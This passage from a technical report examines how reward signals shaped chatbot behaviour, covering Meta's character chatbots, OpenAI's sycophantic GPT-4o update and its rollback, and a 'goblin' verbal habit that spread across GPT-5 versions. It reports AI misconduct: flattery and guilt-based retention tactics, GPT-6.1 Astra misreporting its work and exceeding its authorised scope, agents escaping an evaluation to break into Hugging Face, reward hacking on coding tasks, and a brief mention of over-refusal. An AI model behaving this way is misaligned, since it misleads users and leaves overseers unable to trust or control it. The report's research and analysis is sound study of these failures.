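Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give an answer a thumbs-up. In a small study, these models' results largely agreed with the preference reward model's, and their scores generally rose from version 7 to version 12. Version 12 was the one that failed, so this agreement is not very reassuring.

The team decided against training the policy directly on these signals because it found several ways the policy could earn them without writing better answers. Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model learned to undervalue questions and favour long replies. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. A policy could exploit this through flattery, which the team compared to the sycophancy OpenAI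 had reported in ChatGPT.

Other errors came from the context. Romantic role-play and image requests drew different proportions of positive and negative feedback, so a model could predict the rating from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. It could also score a poor reply highly because the user had been happy a moment earlier.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers did train on such a signal. They built a reward model to predict "love" reactions to messages and gave it different weights in two new versions of a chatbot. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the higher weight produced more love reactions, but the version trained with it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. If users tend to leave love reactions when they say goodbye, as Meta found with thumbs-up, a model can get more of these reactions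 by saying goodbye sooner.

Meta kept the user signals only as extra scores for ranking answers in rejection sampling. This lets them influence which existing answer becomes a training example, without letting reinforcement learning keep pushing the policy towards whatever raises them.

### Engagement as a target

This process can make a chatbot more engaging, but people may return to a companion that does them no good. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of designing systems for warmth, responsiveness and continued use, so companies should not dismiss dependence as misuse by a few customers.

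The best evidence here comes from randomised trials with 3,534 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, then followed participants for four weeks. Relationship-seeking models appealed to people immediately but became less appealing over time, while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. Participants had no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health over the four weeks.

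Given those results, a seven-day A/B test would capture the early appeal but end before much of it had worn off. A longer test of the same kind might not help, because people who were attached to a chatbot without enjoying it would still come back and raise breadth. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most appeal and attachment, so a developer who looked only for extreme behaviour could miss the problem.

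Some companion apps use cruder methods to keep users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what chatbots say when a user tries to leave, such as "I exist solely for you". According to the summary of its findings in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of six major apps used guilt, fear of missing out or similar tactics, and these increased engagement.

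Evidence on loneliness is more mixed. A Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a rival service, found that heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in (PhillyVoice, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds*, 2026). This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes survey responses in which some users wrote that character chatbots eased their loneliness and helped them get through the day, while others had become dependent or avoided real contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

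Meta can reasonably argue that engagement reflected some real improvements. By version 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8%. Answers were also slightly shorter in version 15 than in version 1, so the later gains did not come from longer answers. But none of the published measures covers loneliness, dependence or sycophancy. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% to 63.0% by version 8. The team counted this as an improvement, but a model that flattered its users more would probably score higher too.

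The team says it applied Llama 3.1's safety standards and ran automatic checks when people created characters, when they chatted, and on sampled conversations. A character that failed a required check could not go live, and human reviewers assessed uncertain cases. Each new model also had to pass automatic tests and red teaming before release. These measures target prohibited content, so they would not detect a permitted conversation that leaves someone more isolated.

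They also depend on what the company permits. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that an internal document revealed in summer 2025 had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. A model could follow such a rule and pass every test based on it. Meta then barred its chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers, and in January 2026 announced that it would block teenagers' access to the characters until a revised version was ready.

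In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters. Existing characters remain available, and Meta is moving them to its latest models.

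## GPT-4o in April 2025: a sycophantic update and its withdrawal

Meta kept thumbs-up ratings out of its reinforcement learning partly because a policy could earn them through flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

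### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

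Praise was not the only problem. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

After watching early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults across the service. All users had the older model by late on Tuesday 29 April, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI published its first account that day and a longer one on 2 May.

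OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it too was sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a late-March update that staff called GG; the withdrawn update was called HH. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

The harm extended beyond one weekend. In March, Altman and other executives had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Its reporting doesn't show how many of these crises a less sycophantic version would have prevented.

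### How a new reward signal could tip the balance

OpenAI had built the update as usual by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. The adjustments in this update included changes to the use of user feedback, the memory of past chats and the freshness of the data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

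OpenAI gave one example, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer that points out the flaw scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w and user feedback has the rest, the totals are

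honest = 1.0w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

flattering = 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w

The two are equal when w is 0.7/1.1, or about 64%. Below that, training favours flattery:

| Weight on primary signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At 60%, the primary signal still has more weight than user feedback, and it scores the honest answer higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score because user feedback favours it by a wider margin than the primary signal favours the honest one.

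Two adjustments can also pass when tested separately but fail when combined. Suppose the primary weight starts at 75%, and each adjustment shifts 7 percentage points from it to user feedback. Either adjustment alone lowers the weight to 68%, and the honest answer still scores about 0.05 higher than the flattering one. Both together lower it to 61%, and the flattering answer then scores about 0.03 higher.

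Leads this small can greatly change the trained model. In theory, training to the optimum of the penalised reward multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often, and β is 0.05. The trained model would then flatter the user 20% of the time if the primary weight is 70%, and 69% of the time if it is 60%.

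Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspected that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, which would learn from individually rated answers rather than pairs. He thought this model had probably been too easy to overoptimise, because a policy trained on several rewards will pursue the simplest one. A chatbot can learn to praise every business plan more easily than it can learn to find the flaws in each.

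Lambert also wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain answer, and 10 click thumbs-up and 5 click thumbs-down. Another 1,000 see a flattering answer, and 40 click thumbs-up and 5 click thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings is 67% for the plain answer and 89% for the flattering one. If 100 people in the second group disliked the flattery but clicked nothing, the ratings used to train the reward model would not include their dislike.

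He quoted a related point from John Schulman, one of the researchers who measured overoptimisation in 2022. Schulman thought sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. With thumbs ratings, the same person always does both, and the person rating the review of the business plan is usually the one who wrote the plan.

This account remains a plausible reconstruction, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time and retrains the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite diagnosis: teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But testing every combination of even the three changes OpenAI named would take eight training runs, and nobody has published such a test.

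It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. OpenAI first described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second account it said the update had introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be accurate if ratings had previously influenced training less directly, for instance by helping to select examples, as they did at Meta.

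The memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert pointed out that such features are very hard to test because the tester has to invent users with different histories. A prompt sent from an account with no history would not reveal the problem.

### Why preferences reward agreement

Researchers had connected sycophancy with human preferences well before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) showed that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. It also followed a 52-billion-parameter assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Training on preferences can therefore increase some forms of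 sycophancy without clearly changing others.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two steps. When labellers favour answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Optimisation then increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, a model might flatter in 10% of its answers overall but in 30% of the top-scoring tenth. Rejection sampling that keeps only that tenth would triple the share of flattery in the next round's training examples.

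But preference training may not be where most sycophancy begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. The figures below are percentages of sycophantic responses after SFT and then after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
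|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase came during a final stage of OLMo 3's training, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers instead of preferences. Its score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. In each model, the four datasets that produced the most internal activity associated with sycophancy were all supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets.

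These results do not contradict OpenAI's diagnosis. The open models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test a reward made from users' ratings. It also compared training stages of the same model, whereas the April regression occurred between two versions that had both had preference training. A model can acquire most of its sycophancy from SFT and still become much more sycophantic when a developer changes the reward. The study does give OpenAI a reason to check the rest of the update, including the fresher data, and not only the thumbs ratings.

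### Measuring sycophancy

The three tests also show why a developer needs more than one measure. The first, SycEval, gives the model a maths or medical question and then challenges its answer in four increasingly forceful ways, ending with a citation. It separates cases where the model gives up a correct answer from those where it corrects a wrong one.

In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose the user's side. Between pretraining and its final version, SmolLM3 became less likely to abandon a correct answer (65.9% to 42.6%) but more likely to side with the user's opinion (71.4% to 91.7%), so averaging the two tests' scores would hide both changes.

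The third test, ELEPHANT, is closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o. A judge model checks whether advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Some prompts are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the community found the writer at fault. Others present the same dispute from each side. A model that tells both people they were not at fault must be wrong about at least one of them, so this part of the test doesn't require agreement on who was.

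Validation is sometimes the right response, so a launch test should also include conversations where warmth is appropriate, such as one with a person who has just lost a parent.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI's launch review did not include a sycophancy test, although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Its offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results for behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror the user, but had not yet made this work part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

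OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused mainly on malicious users seeking help with direct harm, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of these tests covered a well-meaning user with a bad business plan. OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, then A/B tested these with some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of HH, the candidate that became the update, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

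This test was poorly suited to finding the fault because OpenAI's A/B measures include thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. Flattery that raised the reward in training would therefore also improve A/B results. Choosing the favourite of several tested candidates could add to the problem, because it works like rejection sampling on whole models. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, the most flattering had an advantage.

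Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and the two published accounts of their warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specifically that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

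OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert had some sympathy, since he estimated that the company checks roughly a hundred or more signals before a release, and almost all of them looked strong. Odd behaviour is also common in new models. For example, many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than the version before it, but the faults were minor.

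A developer cannot block every release that makes a tester uneasy, but OpenAI could have measured the behaviour testers complained about before deciding whether to release the update. It could have given both versions a few hundred personal or creative prompts and counted how often each answered with over-the-top validation.

Lambert blamed the model's flattery on a training and evaluation error, rejecting some people's view that OpenAI had intended it. He wrote that increasing retention was not remotely on the minds of the people who train behaviour at leading AI companies. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI. These accounts can both be true, because the company could use retention to choose between candidate models even if the people training them weren't aiming for it.

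### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts, OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- give more weight to expert testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other offline and A/B tests
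- weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose from several default personalities.

The first substantial evidence came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that changing the system prompt is easier than changing post-training but less effective. The company therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5.

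*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had already described a method of this kind. The researchers trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activity to recognise sycophantic answers, then combined its score with the ordinary reward using an adjustable weight. In the business-plan example with a primary weight of 60%, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the flattering answer's total from 0.72 to 0.62, below the honest answer's 0.68.

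On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. The slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. As with OpenAI's rules for refusals, the offline result could overstate the improvement if the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test score. The A/B figures at least come from a random sample of real answers.

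Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an outside comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it launched the April update, and it later added a test for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of the default model with one released on 3 October. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that the October version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for conversations about distress.

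However, OpenAI did not always hold back a model with a known regression. The GPT-5 card reports that the model replacing GPT-4o did significantly worse than its predecessor on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Manual review found that the sexual content was of low severity. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements, especially in these two categories.

### The return of a warmer tone

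GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it kept the older model for paying subscribers, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of customers still used it, or about 800,000 of 800 million weekly users. One of them started crying when he learned it would be withdrawn, as Schechner reported in *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (2026).

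OpenAI intended the reduction in validation as a fix, but these users saw it as a regression. In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. By the end of November, customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", which fulfilled one of OpenAI's promises.

OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had recently made ChatGPT appear warmer and that returning users remained a key measure of success. That measure had helped HH win its A/B test, but OpenAI now had a sycophancy test to weigh against it.

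A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. It can be kind about the effort behind a business plan and still explain why the plan will fail. But users may give a reply a thumbs-up for leaving out bad news as readily as for being kind, so a developer that makes its model warmer should also count how often the model still points out flaws.

Users still disagree about the result. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported complaints that the flattery was as bad as ever. The writer's own tests suggested otherwise, but there were only five, too few to settle the matter.

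### GPT-6.1 Astra: regression or missed standard

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October for complex tasks with less human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

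Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The greater deception is therefore a regression as well as a missed standard, since a model can miss a standard even if it is better than the last one. OpenAI has not said which two evaluations these were or how much worse the model did.

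The evidence on whether GPT-6.1 stays within its authorised scope is less complete. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, never did. Any failure by GPT-6.1 would therefore be a decline, but there is no published score for it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model as worse at staying within users' limits and reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

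The same article offers a possible explanation. GPT-6.1 had improved at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Training that rewards a model for persisting despite obstacles could also teach it to exceed its limits, much as more safety data had taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation.

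OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 fits its 2025 promise, in which it named deception as a possible reason to block a launch. But the stakes differed from those of an overly flattering chatbot. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, so a model that exceeded its authority was an obvious security risk. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now delay a popular update because its expert testers disliked the tone.

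## GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: a verbal habit that spread between versions

The worst of GPT-4o's sycophancy arrived in one update, so OpenAI could largely undo it by restoring the previous version. Later in 2025, its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a milder fault that grew over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant for one optional personality, and describes how the habit spread to answers that the signal never scored.

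### From a curiosity to a clue

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not publish how common the words were before the launch. If 4 in every 10,000 answers had mentioned a goblin before it, 11 would have afterwards. Few users would notice that, and one "little goblin" can be charming. No evaluation score had fallen sharply, and the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

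Users and staff both noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

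To compare the rates, we can divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Responses with the Nerdy prompt therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt could not fully explain the habit.

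### Auditing the reward signals

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its programming agent, to go through answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. An invented example for one task shows what this can reveal:

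| Reward signal | Average score with a creature word | Average score without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Nerdy style | 0.74 | 0.62 | +0.12 |

Comparing answers to the same task matters because goblins are more common in answers to some tasks, such as requests for fantasy stories. If those answers happened to score highly, a comparison across all tasks would make goblins look well rewarded, even if mentioning them had no effect on the score.

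In OpenAI's audit, the signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, giving creature words a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. A signal with no preference would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets.

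The audit does not show that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. A tester could separate the two effects by removing the goblin from one answer, adding a goblin to another, and scoring both again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses this kind of two-way test. It samples 50 pairs of answers for each reward model, proposes reasons for the model's preferences, and keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the model's preferences differed from people's and the edits changed them as predicted.

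OpenAI also had to know which word to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features without needing a list of suspected ones. In one set of comparisons, nine of the ten strongest features involved length or formatting, which a search for suspicious words would have missed.

Human labels can favour particular words too, as Meta found when it compared chosen and rejected answers from its character chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a weak preference of this kind. They listed words that Llama 3.2's chat model used more than its base model, such as "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had many more of these words. In 4,039 ratings, people preferred the version with more of them 52.4% of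 the time.

A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score that version only about 0.1 points higher. But with the KL penalty from the GPT-4o example (β = 0.05), training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the model producing it by nearly seven, so a preference too slight for any labeller to notice can become an obvious verbal habit.

### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

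The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, OpenAI tracked how often answers mentioned them during training, both with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can also make it more likely under others.

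When mentions rise by the same proportion with and without the original prompt, the rise without it can look negligible. If mentions doubled from 3.9% to 7.8% of Nerdy responses and from 0.05% to 0.1% of all others, the second increase would be only 0.05 percentage points. But in a million responses, 25,000 would be Nerdy and contain 1,950 mentions, while the other 975,000 would contain 975, still a third of the total.

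Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. One behaviour was saying "goblin" in answers to all sorts of questions. They measured how much more often each model showed the behaviour under its training prompt than under the others.

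The habit spread widely when the model was trained with a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", but less when the prompt called for an unusual character. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They propose that all prompts share a default persona, and that training with a prompt close to it changes that shared part.

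In an experiment that supports this, the team first used ordinary web text with no goblins to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default. When the model later learned the goblin habit under the playful prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 51.3 percentage points, compared with 61.9 without this preparation. For sycophancy, the same preparation reduced the gap from 26.0 points to 5.6. Rewarding a quirk may therefore be riskier in a personality that resembles the default assistant than in an eccentric one.

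This fits OpenAI's case better than it first seems to. Nerdy was a distinctive character, and the habit remained 78 times as common there as elsewhere, so the researchers' measure would class it as narrow. But that measure weights every prompt equally, and nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic came from outside Nerdy, so even a small amount of spread produced many mentions of goblins.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the spread, a KL penalty that keeps a chosen reference persona stable during training. In supervised fine-tuning, behaviours that would otherwise have spread stayed largely confined to the training prompt, as a developer would want for an optional personality. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while the model kept its gains in accuracy.

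### How GPT-5.5 inherited it

Large developers often fine-tune a new model on answers written by an earlier one. OpenAI describes how this could turn a rewarded word into an inherited one:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a goblin.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins.
3. Some of these answers become SFT examples.
4. The model trained on those examples uses the word more readily, including in answers that may become training data later.

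The habit could spread without the increase in any single version looking alarming. If each version raised the share of answers with creature words by half, the share would grow from 1% to 3.4% after three versions.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared in the same way, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI understood the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded.

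Research on copied style makes this route plausible. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined twelve public models descended from two models trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had since trained the descendants further, ten of them without any more of R1's answers. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, compared the resulting patterns with those of several possible teachers, and identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve. Traces of a style learned in SFT can therefore survive later preference training and reinforcement learning. However, the test measured sentence structure, and a single conspicuous word may be easier to train away.

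OpenAI did not publish an ablation that isolates the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Because GPT-5.5 began training early, the Nerdy reward may also have acted on it directly. Four training runs could separate the two causes: one with only the reward, one with only the creature-word examples, one with both, and one with neither. If the habit grew in the run with only the examples, inheritance through supervised fine-tuning would be enough to explain it.

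The report also leaves open whether the model had acquired a habit or was saying what it expected a grader to like. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for that difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, but nobody has published such a test of the model's use of goblins. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. If each copy then writes in the style its supposed grader rewards, the model is seeking reward. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, this tendency grew as reinforcement learning went on.

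### What each repair could undo

OpenAI made four repairs, which act at different points:

| Repair | What it changes | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Removes the prompt that drew the most goblins | The habit in all other responses |
| Removing the reward signal | Stops new training from favouring creature words | What trained models have already learned, and examples already collected |
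| Filtering the training data | Gives the next model fewer examples to copy | What trained models have already learned, and tics that nobody has listed |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | Discourages the words in a finished model | The habit in the weights, and in products without the instruction |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 visibly reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If Nerdy users then received ordinary responses, mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring it was quick and needed no retraining, but it took away a personality that some users had chosen.

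Removing the signal is safer than penalising one word. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect training towards another. A penalty on "goblin" alone might have produced more gremlins or raccoons, because the signal would still have rewarded other features that made an answer seem nerdy.

Filtering needs some judgement as well. Deleting every example with a frog in it would mostly have removed sensible answers.

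When employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, only the fourth repair was available. OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt, which works much like a system prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the line forbids mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The line became public when OpenAI posted Codex material on GitHub, and it appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that such prompts are usually as short as possible, and guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the line.

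Zhao and colleagues' results for a more serious behaviour suggest that an instruction may only partly suppress a trained habit. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. An instruction to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. OpenAI published no comparable figure for its Codex instruction, but it did publish a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references back.

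### Preferences that a word filter may miss

References to goblins were easy to find in the training data once OpenAI looked for them. Other traits may pass from one model to another without any distinctive word to search for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model told to love owls could write number sequences that gave the same preference to another model trained on them.

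In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) looked for the effect in ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. After discarding unfaithful paraphrases and any that contained words linked to the animal, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a control copy on paraphrases from a model that had not been told to love an animal.

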